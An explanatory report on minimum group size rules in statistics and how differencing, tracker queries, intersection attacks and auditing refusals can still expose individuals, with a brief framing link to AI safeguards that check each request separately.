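# Minimum group size rules: how they leak individuals, and what that shows about AI safeguards

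## What a minimum group size rule does and does not promise

A minimum group size rule, or threshold rule, lets an organisation publish a figure only if it covers at least a set number of people. Statistical agencies apply such rules to census and health tables, and survey firms apply them to the results they give employers. The aim is to let readers learn about a group without learning about any one member. The rules take little effort to run and are easy to explain to the people they protect. But they check each figure separately, and a reader can sometimes combine several figures to work out what one person answered. Statisticians have known about this weakness for decades.

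Some AI systems now depend on similar rules. A tool that summarises chatbot conversations may report a topic only if enough conversations touched on it, and many safeguards allow or block each request based on its content, regardless of what the same user asked before. How far the statisticians' experience applies to these systems depends on how the rule works and fails, so the report explains that first.

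### Tables, records and the duty of confidentiality

A census produces microdata, a file with one row for each person and one column for each thing they reported. The agency that runs the census rarely publishes this file and instead publishes tables. Each entry in a table is called a cell, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 in one district.

Reporting only totals hides a good deal about people, but not everything. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a handbook for European statistical offices, gives the example of an area with 70 residents, where a table of marital status by sex shows one single woman. A neighbour can recognise her in the table, which statisticians call identification, but already knew that she was single. A second table splits the same people by hours worked and shows that she works 15 hours or less. The neighbour has now learned something new about her, which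 is called attribute disclosure. The chapter also describes an area of 184 people in the 2001 UK census with just one man aged 85 or over. Another table broke the residents down by health. Without protection, anyone living there could have learned that he was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

Agencies have a legal duty to prevent this. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) cites sections 8 and 9(a) of Title 13 of the US Code for information that the Census Bureau collects, and a different law, with a different level of protection, for the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Section 9 forbids any publication from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. It doesn't set a minimum group size, so an agency that follows a threshold rule may still fail in its duty if a reader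 can identify someone's data from what it publishes.

### The rule, and the numbers in use

Let S be the set of people that a figure covers, |S| the number of people in it, and k the chosen minimum. The rule is then:

publish the figure for S only if |S| ≥ k.

The test depends only on the size of S, not on its members' answers or on the figures the organisation has already published about other groups that overlap with S. If a group is too small, the publisher either withholds the figure (suppression) or merges the group into a broader one (coarsening). As the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains, these have been the only two methods the agency can use since June 2026, and in August its staff were still writing the guidelines for using them.

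Who counts as S varies. In a health table, S is normally the people in the cell itself, such as the six patients over 85 who had a certain operation. In a staff survey, S is usually everyone in the unit who responded. A survey firm with a minimum of ten may therefore report that 10% of a ten-person team are unhappy, even though that 10% is one person.

Among health bodies, CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare and Medicaid programmes, has one of the more detailed policies. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) bars researchers who use the agency's records from reporting any cell with a value from 1 to 10. That makes k equal to 11, except that researchers may report zeros. The policy also bars any figure from which a reader could derive a value of 1 to 10. OpenSAFELY, a platform on which researchers analyse health records, has a lower threshold than CMS. Its *Updated disclosure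 control guidance* (2023) raised the suppression threshold to 7 and also required researchers to round their counts.

For census tables, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has used the 10-5 rule, under which analysts withhold counts below ten and round the rest to the nearest five. The best-known thresholds in American official statistics instead determine which places get tables. The Census Bureau (2026) publishes one-year estimates from its American Community Survey only for areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set. These thresholds do not stop a cell inside a table from covering very few people.

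Ten is also the usual number in workplace surveys run by governments. US federal agencies took over their own staff surveys in 2026, as Kupor (2026) told their heads in the memo *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*. In the accompanying guide, *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tells agencies to suppress results for any group with fewer than 10 respondents. OPM treats ten as a minimum and wants a higher number where a combination of attributes could identify someone even in a larger group. The NHS Staff Survey (2026), which about 750,000 British health workers answer each year, reports findings to employers only for groups of ten or more.

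Commercial practice is looser. Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff-survey product, requires at least five responses by default, according to Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*. Customers can lower that minimum to three or four, according to *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*. By contrast, the Partnership for Public Service's *Data Dashboard*, which reports the non-profit's survey of US federal staff, includes only agencies with 30 or more respondents. That minimum may have as much to do with statistical reliability as with privacy.

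### Where the number ten came from

The spread in minimum group sizes, from 3 to 30, suggests that nobody has derived the right value. In *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022), Felix Ritchie of the University of the West of England looked for evidence supporting a minimum of ten and found very little.

There is an argument for a minimum of three. Anything published about a cell of one person is about that person. In a cell of two, each member can subtract their own answer from the total and learn the other's. In a cell of three, a member who does this is left with a total for two people and cannot tell who said what. The argument assumes that members do not pool what they know. If they do, no threshold is high enough, because in a cell of k people, any k − 1 who compare notes can work out the last person's answer.

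The main reason to set a minimum above three is to make it harder to subtract one published total from another and expose the few people counted in only one of them. In the early 2000s the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a secure facility that ONS ran for researchers, simulated this on random data and concluded that the chance became negligible above about five. Those simulations are now lost. In 2003 the laboratory raised its threshold from three to ten. Its staff felt that three did not show they were taking the checks seriously, one of them already used ten personally, and a straw poll suggested that the laboratory's users would accept it. Other research centres then adopted ten, and in Ritchie's words, "everyone uses ten because everyone else uses it."

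Ritchie ran new simulations to replace the lost ones. He generated random populations of 500 to 10,000 people, made pairs of tables from them, applied thresholds from 3 to 30, and counted how often a reader could recover a hidden figure by comparing the two. The results depended heavily on what he counted as a failure. The fullest set is in the working-paper version, Ritchie (2021), in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been*. For populations of 5,000, where one table covered everybody and the other only a subset, the share of runs with no failure was:

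| Threshold k | No count of 1 or 2 exposed | No count below k exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 65% | 31% |
| 15 | 66% | 21% |
| 30 | 78% | 20% |

In these runs, raising the minimum from three to ten did not make it any harder for readers to isolate one or two people. Higher thresholds did worse at keeping every group smaller than k hidden. Part of that is arithmetic, because a leftover group of 20 counts as a failure when k is 30 but not when k is 3. Still, an organisation that believes groups under 30 are unsafe has to judge its rule by the right-hand column.

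In the first column, high thresholds look better in smaller populations. With 500 people, the share of clean runs rose from 5% at a threshold of three to 33% at ten and 52% at thirty. Ritchie also found grounds for what he calls cautious optimism in real data. In the three datasets he tried, the largest an employee survey of about 19,000 people, subtracting one table from another never exposed a count of one or two. He could not say why real data behaved better than simulated data, but suspected that simulations produce more rare cases.

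He concluded that he had no evidence that a threshold of ten manages risk better or worse than other values. The only dependable effect of a higher threshold was that fewer cells could be published. On his account, institutions are left to choose a threshold based on their own comfort and how the choice will look to outsiders.

Published tables also need to look safe. sdcTools warns that people may stop answering censuses if they see many small cells and conclude that nobody is protecting them. ONS has found that false impressions are common. It asked "friendly intruders" to pick individuals out of planned census outputs, and they were on average 74% confident in their claims, although they knew that the office had altered some of the figures. A threshold removes the small numbers that prompt such guesses, which is a benefit even where it doesn't stop a determined reader.

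### Twelve staff and one question

Suppose a department has 12 staff, and their employer runs a yearly survey with k = 5. One question asks whether they plan to leave within a year, and all 12 respond. Six work nights and six work days, so the survey firm may report on each shift as well as on the whole department.

| | Plan to leave | Plan to stay | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 6 | 0 | 6 |
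| Day shift | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All staff | 7 | 5 | 12 |

All three rows pass the rule because each covers at least five people. The department's manager draws up the rota, so she knows who works nights. She doesn't have to pick anyone out to learn from the top row that they all plan to leave. sdcTools calls this group attribute disclosure, describes it as "a much neglected threat", and gives a near-identical case in which all six married people in an area work full time.

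The day-shift row also reveals individual answers to the day worker who plans to leave. Knowing their own answer, they can tell that all five colleagues plan to stay. The manager knows only that one of the six plans to leave, so she has a one-in-six chance of guessing who. If she remembers who asked for a reference last month, she can make a better guess.

If the firm applied the minimum to every cell instead of every row, it would have to hide the 1 on the day shift. It would still publish the 6 on the night shift, and also the 0 beside it if it exempted zeros as CMS does. Those two entries expose the whole shift.

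Percentages can also reveal groups smaller than the minimum. In one of Ritchie's examples, a table shows 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54, of whom 92% are white. People come in whole numbers, so 11 are white and one is not, although the published base of 12 meets a threshold of ten. Ritchie also tested a real dataset of 686 charity records. At each threshold from 6 to 25, all the leftover groups implied by the percentages were below the minimum, but the tables themselves needed no suppression, so a checker who looked only at the published counts would have passed them. Ritchie thinks that clearer guidance for checkers, or software that always displays both categories, would help more here than a bigger k.

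A larger k makes unanimous groups rarer. If each person independently had a 90% chance of giving the same answer, a group of six would be unanimous about 53% of the time, a group of ten 35%, and a group of thirty 4%. But colleagues do not answer independently. The night shift shares a rota and a supervisor, and whatever makes one of them leave may well make the others leave too. Raising k to ten would also leave this department with only one reportable row, the one for all staff. And the argument for a minimum of three fails for a group of any size when everyone agrees, because a reader does not need to separate the members' answers.

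### k-anonymity and l-diversity

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty with microdata, which are files of individual records. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a standard for these files called k-anonymity. It separates the columns an outsider might already know about a person, such as age, postcode or shift, from the sensitive ones the outsider would like to learn. Samarati and Sweeney called the first kind quasi-identifiers. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. This is the minimum group size rule again, with S as a set of rows that have the same quasi-identifier values.

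Suppose the employer releases the department's 12 answers as a file without names, with one row per person and columns for shift and answer. Every row matches five others on shift, so the file is 6-anonymous and meets k = 5. If the employer adds a column for age and three of the night workers are over 50, those three form a group that is too small, and the employer has to coarsen the ages or drop them. In both versions, a reader can't tell which row belongs to which night worker, but can still learn what each of them answered, because all six gave the same answer.

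Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this failure in 2006 as a homogeneity attack and proposed l-diversity to prevent it. In its simplest form, l-diversity requires each group of look-alike rows to contain at least l different sensitive values. With l = 2, the night shift fails, as it should. The day shift passes because it has five workers staying and one leaving, yet anyone who guesses that a given day worker is staying will be right five times out of six.

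A stricter form measures how evenly the answers are spread. If p is the share of the group that gave each answer, the sum of −p log p over the answers (the entropy) must be at least log l. The day shift fails with l = 2, because its entropy is 0.45 in natural logarithms and log 2 is 0.69. On a yes-or-no question with l = 2, only an exact three-three split would pass, and few employers would pay for a survey that showed them results only in that case.

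A diversity rule can also reveal what a group thinks by hiding its result, because the decision to hide it depends on the answers, whereas a size rule depends only on the number of respondents. A manager who knows both rules, and knows that six people on the night shift responded, enough to meet the size rule, can conclude from the missing row that they all agreed, and can probably guess which way.

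### One figure at a time

Even if every group in every table held a mix of answers, |S| ≥ k would still check each figure separately. It passes the result for all 12 staff and would also pass a result for any 11 of them, but it doesn't limit what a reader can infer from the two together. Some publishers' rules go further. CMS bars derivable values, and when a group in Glint is too small, the product also hides the next smallest one to stop managers from using "simple math" (Microsoft, *Viva Glint Ask the Experts series*, 2024).

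Such additions cover only the combinations that somebody thought to check. Ritchie points out that for any table A, there is some table B that would isolate a single person if one were subtracted from the other. An agency can decline to publish B, but to be sure that nobody could assemble it from other tables, the agency would have to know every past and future table made from the same data.

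## Combining permitted totals to isolate one person

Suppose the department from the survey example runs its survey again a year later. It still has 12 staff, all of them respond, and the minimum is still five. The survey firm's report has a filter for length of service, and the manager uses it to look up two figures:

| | Respondents | Plan to leave |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 12 | 4 |
| Staff with over a year's service | 11 | 3 |
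| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Both of the firm's rows pass the rule. But only one person joined in the past year, and the manager knows who he is because she hired him. When she subtracts one row from the other, she gets a figure for him alone and learns that he plans to leave. Statisticians call this differencing. In the earlier example, the night shift's answers were exposed because they were unanimous, but differencing works however people answer. If only three of the 12 had planned to leave, the manager would have learned that the newcomer planned to stay.

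A higher minimum does little to prevent this. In a company of 1,000, a minimum of 500 still permits one figure for all 1,000 people and another for the 999 who have been there over a year. Reporting percentages instead of counts doesn't help either, because 33% of 12 people can only be four and 27% of 11 can only be three. Averages protect people somewhat better. If the question asked for a score from 1 to 5, the newcomer's score is 12 times the average for all staff minus 11 times the average for the others. If the averages are rounded to two decimal places, the result is off by at most 0.115, which is small enough to identify a whole-number score. With one decimal place, it can be off by 1.15, which leaves two or three possible scores.

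The two totals can come from different reports. A dashboard that updates as responses arrive shows the result for 11 people and then, after the last one replies, for 12. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives a medical example in which someone who knows that Mr. X is in a database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. She adds that encrypting the data would not prevent this, because the leak happens when the database is working correctly.

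A reader may not need a second total. Smith and Elliot (2008) point out in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts* that people can subtract anyone whose answers they already know. They measure the risk as the chance that subtracting a random sample of known people leaves a count of zero, which rules out that answer for everybody left. Suppose a colleague knows how six of the 12 staff answered. If four people plan to leave, there is a 3% chance that the six include all four, which would show that the other six plan to stay. If only one person plans to leave, the chance is 50%.

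### Two maps of the same place

Census offices run into differencing when they publish figures for more than one set of boundaries, because users want tables for health districts, postcodes and grid squares, whose edges rarely match. In *Geographically intelligent disclosure control for flexible aggregation of census data*, Young, Martin and Skinner give an invented example of two zones, one entirely inside the other. The larger zone has 10 benefit claimants aged 16 to 20 and the smaller has nine. The larger also has 12 non-claimants aged 21 to 30, and the smaller has 11. The other counts shown are identical. Each table covers more than 70 people, but subtracting one from the other leaves a small area with just two, a claimant aged 16 to 20 and a non-claimant aged 21 to 30, and a neighbour would know which of them claimed benefits.

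Readers can also add zones together before subtracting. Two districts on one map may cover the same area as two districts on another plus a few houses, so subtracting one combined total from the other gives the figure for those houses. Zones that only partly overlap are safer because, as Young and colleagues explain, a reader who has a table for each can't tell which residents live in the shared part.

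In the late 1990s Oliver Duke-Williams and Phil Rees, geographers at Leeds, used a synthetic population of Yorkshire and Humberside to measure how often such slivers would arise on British maps. Their software, DIFFGEOG, laid one set of boundaries over another and looked for leftover areas below the census minimum. Subtracting the combined total of all the standard areas that fit inside a requested zone from the zone's own total gives the total for a ring just inside its edge, which they called an inner halo. Subtracting the zone's total from the combined total of the standard areas that cover it gives the total for a ring just outside, called an outer halo.

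According to the University of Leeds' *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a summary of the project, the census offices' existing practice of publishing tables for both postal sectors and enumeration districts (the small areas that census staff covered) left no ring below the minimum. Regular grid squares did create risks, perhaps because a grid cuts through settlements. The team found that it could avoid these risks by varying the size of the squares until each held more than the minimum number of people.

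The UK offices took a simpler approach and published counts only for areas made by adding up the smallest output areas. Subtracting one such area from another always leaves whole output areas, each large enough to publish. However, these counts don't give figures for areas whose boundaries cut through an output area, and health service reorganisations regularly create such boundaries.

Some of the same researchers thought the danger was overstated. In *Measuring Confidentiality Risks in Census Data*, Openshaw, Duke-Williams and Rees (1997) noted that the 1991 census set a minimum of 50 people for small-area tables. Finding a leftover area with fewer than 50 showed only that someone had breached "an arbitrary minimum size rule". The census offices had also randomly altered the 1991 counts before publishing them. An outsider trying to match census figures to other databases would have to work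 with poorer data and different coding, and would probably make many more false matches than true ones. Much of what the census records, such as how many cars a household has, is also visible from the road.

They proposed measuring exposure directly, by treating a person as at risk if every published cell that includes them has a count of one. This is a better guide than the size of the leftover area, since people in a group of 45 are hardly more exposed than people in a group of 50. But the leftover area with two people in it is still worrying, and the argument about poor data applies more to strangers with databases than to a manager who knows whom she hired. The risk is not only theoretical. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a Harvard course, cites a 2013 account by Ziv of a differencing attack on the Israeli census.

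### Banning very large groups as well

The newcomer's manager needed a total for all 12 staff and another for 11 of them. One possible fix is to refuse figures for very large groups as well as very small ones. If the data cover n people, the system answers only for groups of at least k and at most n − k people. With n = 12 and k = 5, that permits groups of five, six or seven, so the manager can get neither total.

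She can still ask about the day shift, which the newcomer works. It has six people, and five of them have over a year's service. Both groups pass the two-sided rule, and subtracting one group's total from the other's exposes him as before.

This works because the manager knows enough about the newcomer to find a mid-sized group that he belongs to. Schlörer, a medical researcher, had described the method in the 1970s and called the formula that picks out the rest of the group a tracker. In 1979, *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that a questioner could succeed without knowing this much about the person. If a database answers questions about any group a user can describe by combining characteristics with "and", "or" and "not", one well-chosen group T is enough to expose everybody in it.

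Let C be a description that fits the target, and let q(C) be the count that the system would return for people who fit it, if it were willing to. A general tracker is any group T whose size satisfies

2k ≤ |T| ≤ n − 2k.

The questioner then calculates

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(all).

Together, the first two terms count everyone who doesn't fit C once, because each of those people is either in T or outside it. They count everyone who fits C twice. Subtracting the total number of people therefore leaves the number who fit C.

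The limits on the size of T ensure that the system answers the queries. C has fewer than k members, so adding them to T, or to everyone outside T, can't push either group above n − k. The system refuses q(all) because that group is too large, but the questioner can get it by adding q(T) and q(not T).

In a company with 100 staff and k = 5, the system answers for groups of 5 to 95 people, and a tracker can have 10 to 90. Let T be the 40 people in sales, including the target, who is the only person who joined this month.

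| Question | People counted |
|---|---|
| Joined this month or works in sales | 40 |
| Joined this month or works outside sales | 61 |
| Everyone (40 in sales + 60 outside) | 100 |

The target is already among the 40 people in sales, so including them leaves the first count at 40 and raises the count of the 60 outside sales to 61. The result is 40 + 61 − 100 = 1, which confirms that exactly one person joined this month. The questioner then changes the description to "joined this month and plans to leave". If the target plans to leave, the second count stays at 61 and the answer is 1. If not, the second count drops to 60 and the answer is 0. Every count the system reports covers at least 40 people.

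The formula also works for sums of money. Denning and colleagues illustrate it with an invented college of 12 employees and k = 2, in which Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. They use the men as T. The men and Dodd earn $119,000 in total, the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000, and all 12 employees earn $194,000. Dodd's salary is therefore $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, or $15,000. The same T would work for any of Dodd's colleagues, and each calculation takes at most six questions.

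The questioner needs a description that fits only the target. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department would find two people who fit, and could not tell which of them earned $15,000. But a few facts are usually enough. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records.

Trackers are also common. Denning and colleagues proved that a database has one whenever n is at least 4k and its records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. With k = 5, 20 records with eleven different job titles among them would be enough. Schlörer calculated that if each characteristic is evenly spread, more than 99% of the possible groups will often be trackers, so a questioner could find one by guessing. Denning and colleagues acknowledged in 1979 that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases.

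Raising k above n/4 rules out general trackers, but Denning and colleagues then use two groups, one inside the other, which works up to k = n/3. For 100 people, a minimum of 33 would already limit the system to groups of 33 to 67. Above n/3, trackers built around a particular person usually still work. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't both answer exact questions about arbitrary groups and keep every individual's record completely secret. They also doubted that limiting the kinds of question would help much, because users can assemble complicated groups from the answers to simple ones. An agency that publishes a fixed set of tables is less exposed than the databases they studied, as long as it doesn't also let users build their own tables.

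### Overlapping files from two publishers

Differencing and trackers rely on arithmetic with totals. Files of individual records allow a different attack, which involves no subtraction and works even when the files' publishers don't know about each other.

Two hospitals in the same city each release a file of discharged patients, without names. One file is 4-anonymous and the other 6-anonymous, with postcode area, age band and nationality as the quasi-identifiers. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she has recently been to both hospitals. He finds her group in each file:

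| | Conditions recorded in Alice's group |
|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (four patients) | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
| Hospital 2 (six patients) | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

AIDS is the only condition that appears in both of Alice's groups. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) give this example in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* and call it an intersection attack. One group contains three different conditions and the other four, so both would have met a diversity rule requiring at least three conditions per group.

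To see how often the attack succeeds, Ganta and colleagues took two sets of census records, one with 30,162 people and the other with 70,187. From each they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and tried to recover the occupations of those 5,000. With k = 5 in both samples, they recovered the exact occupation of about 12% of these people in the smaller dataset and about 60% in the larger. They narrowed the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for more than 60% and about 95%, respectively.

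The larger dataset listed 247 occupations and the smaller only 14. Two groups will probably have several occupations in common when the list is short, but may share only the target's when it is long. How evenly people are spread across the categories also matters. When the researchers tried to recover people's industry, the groups lost more of their protection than with occupation, even though there were only 145 industries, because people were spread more evenly across them.

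A larger k reduced the number of people exposed. A third and fourth release exposed many more people when k was small, but few more when it was large. Diversity rules still left considerable exposure, and so did t-closeness, which requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole file. These rules also removed a great deal of detail. In the larger dataset, groups averaged 45 people under plain k-anonymity with k = 10, almost 450 with a diversity rule added, and almost 1,300 with t-closeness.

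The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. It assumed that he could always find the target's group, though for one of the anonymisation methods a simple approach found the right group only about 70% of the time. And because both samples came from the same records, each person had the same occupation in both. A patient who went to one hospital with flu and another with a broken wrist would have had a different diagnosis in each release, and the employer might have drawn a false conclusion about her. Ganta and colleagues didn't regard their results as a flaw in k-anonymity, since its designers hadn't intended it for separate releases about the same people, but a hospital can't control what other hospitals publish.

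### Checking each new question against the old ones

The obvious defence is query auditing, in which the system records the questions it has answered and refuses a new one if the combined answers would expose someone. Once the manager had the total for all 12 staff, the system would refuse to give her the total for the 11. The US Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the Census* (2020), a guide for statistical offices in other countries, recommends a lighter version, in which extra protection starts automatically when someone requests similar tables several times.

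Comparing each new group with each old one isn't enough. In the company of 100, an auditor that did this would notice that "works outside sales" and "joined this month or works outside sales" differ by one person. But the questioner can avoid asking about the first group by finding the company's total another way. Suppose 50 people work in Leeds and 50 in York, and each site has a mix of sales and other staff. The questioner asks how many people work in sales (40), how many joined this month or work outside sales (61), and how many work at each site. None of these four groups contains another, so the auditor finds no pair to subtract, but 40 + 61 − 50 − 50 still gives 1, the number of people in sales who joined this month.

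The auditor therefore has to consider many answers together. According to Openshaw and colleagues, the 1991 census published about 10,000 counts for each enumeration district. That makes about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion sets of four.

If people's values could be any number at all, the auditor wouldn't have to go through these one by one. Each answer is an equation, and ordinary algebra shows whether the equations together determine anyone's value. Yes-or-no answers are harder, because a reader can also use the fact that each person counts as either 0 or 1. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small case with four people, w, x, y and z, and three totals:

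x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

If the values could be any number, many solutions would fit. With yes-or-no answers, x and y must match, since each is the opposite of z. They can't both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0 and w and z are 1, which means the three totals reveal all four people's answers even though each total covers at least two people.

The simplest way to catch such cases is to list every possible set of answers and see whether someone's answer is the same in all those that fit. For 12 staff there are 4,096 sets, which a computer can check at once. For 100 staff there are more than 10³⁰, and at a billion a second that would take about 40 trillion years. Good software does far better on many real problems, but no known method is fast on all of them. Dwork calls this kind of monitoring computationally infeasible. (The mathematics that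 helps an auditor find such cases can also help an attacker, as the chapter on rebuilding records explains.)

Quicker checks exist, but they refuse some harmless questions. Shmatikov describes one that tests whether each person has a counterpart who gave the opposite answer and belongs to exactly the same groups. Swapping their answers would leave every total unchanged, so no reader can tell which of them gave which answer. The newcomer has no counterpart, because nobody else belongs to the group of 12 but not the group of 11.

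Auditors also have to decide whose questions to count. If the system keeps a separate history for each user, one manager can ask for the total for 12 people, another can ask for the total for 11 of them, and together they can work out the remaining person's figure. One manager with two accounts could do the same. The auditor therefore has to treat all users as one person, which means that earlier questions limit what everyone can learn later. If a site manager gets the figure for the 11 longer-serving staff in the morning, the personnel director can't have the figure for the whole department in the afternoon. In a busy system, a few unimportant queries could block answers that someone later needs.

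### Refusals that disclose

Even an auditor with unlimited computing power and a complete record can expose people by refusing a question. The counterpart check, like many other ways of deciding whether a question is safe, depends on how people answered, so a refusal can reveal their answers, just as a row hidden by a diversity rule can.

Shmatikov's slides include an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to pay. The system reports that three employees' bonuses add up to $15,000. Someone then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The answer would reveal everyone's bonus only if it were $5,000, because then all three must be the same. If the largest were $9,000, the answer would not show who received it, and the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that each employee received $5,000, which is what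 the auditor was trying to hide.

In Nissim's other example, each value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal someone's value to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two people's values and is refused. Both values must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100, because the auditor would have disclosed any other total. The auditor ignores its earlier refusals when it judges later questions, so when the user asks for the sum of the second and third values, it answers 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so it must be very close to 0, and the third must be very close to 50.

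In 2005 Nissim, Krishnaram Kenthapadi and Nina Mishra proposed simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer or refuse based only on the new question and the past questions and answers, all of which the user already has. Users can then predict every refusal, so they learn nothing new from being refused. Refusing to give the figure for 11 staff passes this test if the auditor considers only the sizes of the two groups, because it would have refused however the newcomer had answered.

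The drawback is that the auditor must refuse whenever any answer that fits what the user knows would expose someone, even if the true answer would not. After giving out the $15,000 total, it must always refuse to give the largest bonus, even when that bonus is $9,000, which would expose no one. The rule is more restrictive for yes-or-no questions, because any total might be unanimous, and a unanimous total exposes everyone in the group. An auditor that applied the rule strictly would refuse the manager's first question.

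The auditor is useful on such data only if it allows some chance of a revealing answer, and it must estimate that chance without using the answers. If each person has an independent 30% chance of planning to leave, a group of 12 will be unanimous about 1.4% of the time and a group of five about 17%. Colleagues such as those on the night shift tend to give similar answers, so the true risk is higher.

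*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes another approach to auditing questions about sums, maximums, minimums and similar figures. Its auditor works out everything each refusal reveals and takes this into account, along with the earlier answers, when it decides whether to answer the next question. The calculations are convex optimisation problems, which computers can generally solve efficiently. The method suits salaries better than yes-or-no data, because restricting each value to 0 or 1 removes the convexity that makes the problems tractable. The auditor can only account for answers its own system gave, and in Alice's case neither hospital's records would have included the other's file.

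## Repairs: hiding more cells, rounding, swapping and controlled access

Few publishers try to audit every question. Most alter the figures before release or restrict who can see them. The oldest of these repairs deals with a leak within a single table, where a reader can use the totals to work out a cell that the publisher left blank.

### Hiding more cells

Suppose a company asks 80 staff at three sites whether they plan to leave, and publishes only the table cells that count at least five people. This hides only one cell, the three people in Leeds who plan to leave.

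| | Leave | Undecided | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 3 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| York | 9 | 7 | 12 | 28 |
| Hull | 11 | 10 | 6 | 27 |
| Total | 23 | 25 | 32 | 80 |

Leaving that cell blank doesn't hide its value, because 25 − 8 − 14 = 3. The company also has to blank out a second cell in the Leeds row and another in the "leave" column, where the same subtraction works. Those two blanks then need the same protection. If the company hides the "leave" and "undecided" cells for both Leeds and York, every blank has another blank in its row and in its column. Statisticians call the three extra blanks complementary suppressions.

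A reader can still work out limits for the four hidden numbers. The Leeds blanks must add up to 11, the York blanks to 16, and the blanks in the "leave" column to 12. Let x be the number of Leeds staff who plan to leave. None of the numbers can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 11:

| Hidden cell | True value | In terms of x | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, leave | 3 | x | 0 to 11 |
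| Leeds, undecided | 8 | 11 − x | 0 to 11 |
| York, leave | 9 | 12 − x | 1 to 12 |
| York, undecided | 7 | x + 4 | 4 to 15 |

A reader who knows the company's minimum can also rule out 5 and 6 as values of x, because all four cells would then hold at least five people and the company would have had no reason to hide any. A York manager who knows that nine of her staff plan to leave can work out the other three numbers exactly.

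The ranges also depend on the data. *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) gives a four-cell pattern in which a reader can tell only that a hidden 10 lies between 2 and 15. If the cell diagonally opposite held 1 instead of 8, the range would be 9 to 15.

In larger tables, giving every blank a partner isn't enough. In this example from Cox, every row and column has at least two blanks:

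| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 9 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 6 | hidden | hidden | 6 | 20 |
| Row 3 | hidden | 5 | 5 | hidden | 15 |
| Row 4 | hidden | 5 | 6 | hidden | 25 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 80 |

The blanks in the first two rows add up to 11 + 8 = 19. The blanks in columns B and C add up to 11 + 7 = 18. The two sums cover the same cells, except that the first also includes row 1, column A, so that cell must be 1. Cox concludes that nobody should choose the blanks by hand, or with software that imitates working by hand. An agency can instead treat the choice as an optimisation problem, hiding as few other cells as possible while keeping the range of values a reader could work out for each sensitive cell wide enough. Solving this problem can be very slow for large tables.

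Cox found further weaknesses even when the software does this properly. They matter most for company data, such as total sales, where the likely snooper is a competitor. Under the p-percent rule, an agency hides a total if the second-largest company in it could subtract its own figure and estimate the largest company's to within p%. The agency then chooses other cells to hide so that the range of possible values for the hidden total extends at least p% above and below the true value.

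A reader who knows p can use it to narrow the range for a hidden figure. Suppose a hidden cell contains one company with sales of $100 million, p is 20, and the rest of the table implies a range of $75 million to $130 million. The bottom of the range can be at most 80% of the true figure, so the true figure is at least $93.75 million. The top must be at least 120% of the true figure, so the true figure is at most about $108 million. Cox therefore advises agencies to keep p secret.

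Some statisticians have suggested that agencies publish the ranges, since skilled readers can calculate them anyway. Cox proves that this can reveal every hidden value exactly. If the agency calculates its ranges by assuming that outsiders already know each value to within some percentage either way, the true value is always the midpoint. For hidden values of 10, 5, 7 and 8 and an assumed accuracy of 20%, the agency would publish 9 to 11, 4 to 6, 6 to 8 and 7 to 9.

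Suppression is especially awkward for a census. According to sdcTools, an agency has to hide the same cell in every linked table, and even then suppression doesn't stop differencing. Zayatz's *Disclosure Avoidance Practices and Research at the U.S. Census Bureau* reports that the Bureau published billions of tables from its 2000 census. Coordinating blanks across that many tables would be a huge task, and in small areas many of the blanks would fall on figures that users wanted. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* recounts that for the 1970 and 1980 censuses, the Bureau withheld certain tables for areas with too few people or households. From 1990 it relied mainly on swapping, which leaves no gaps.

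### Swapping households

Swapping changes the records before anyone makes a table. The agency picks a household that stands out, finds one in another area that matches it on a few characteristics, and exchanges their locations. It then makes all its tables from the altered file, so the tables add up and agree with each other. If a reader isolates a household by subtracting one table from another, that household may actually live in a different area.

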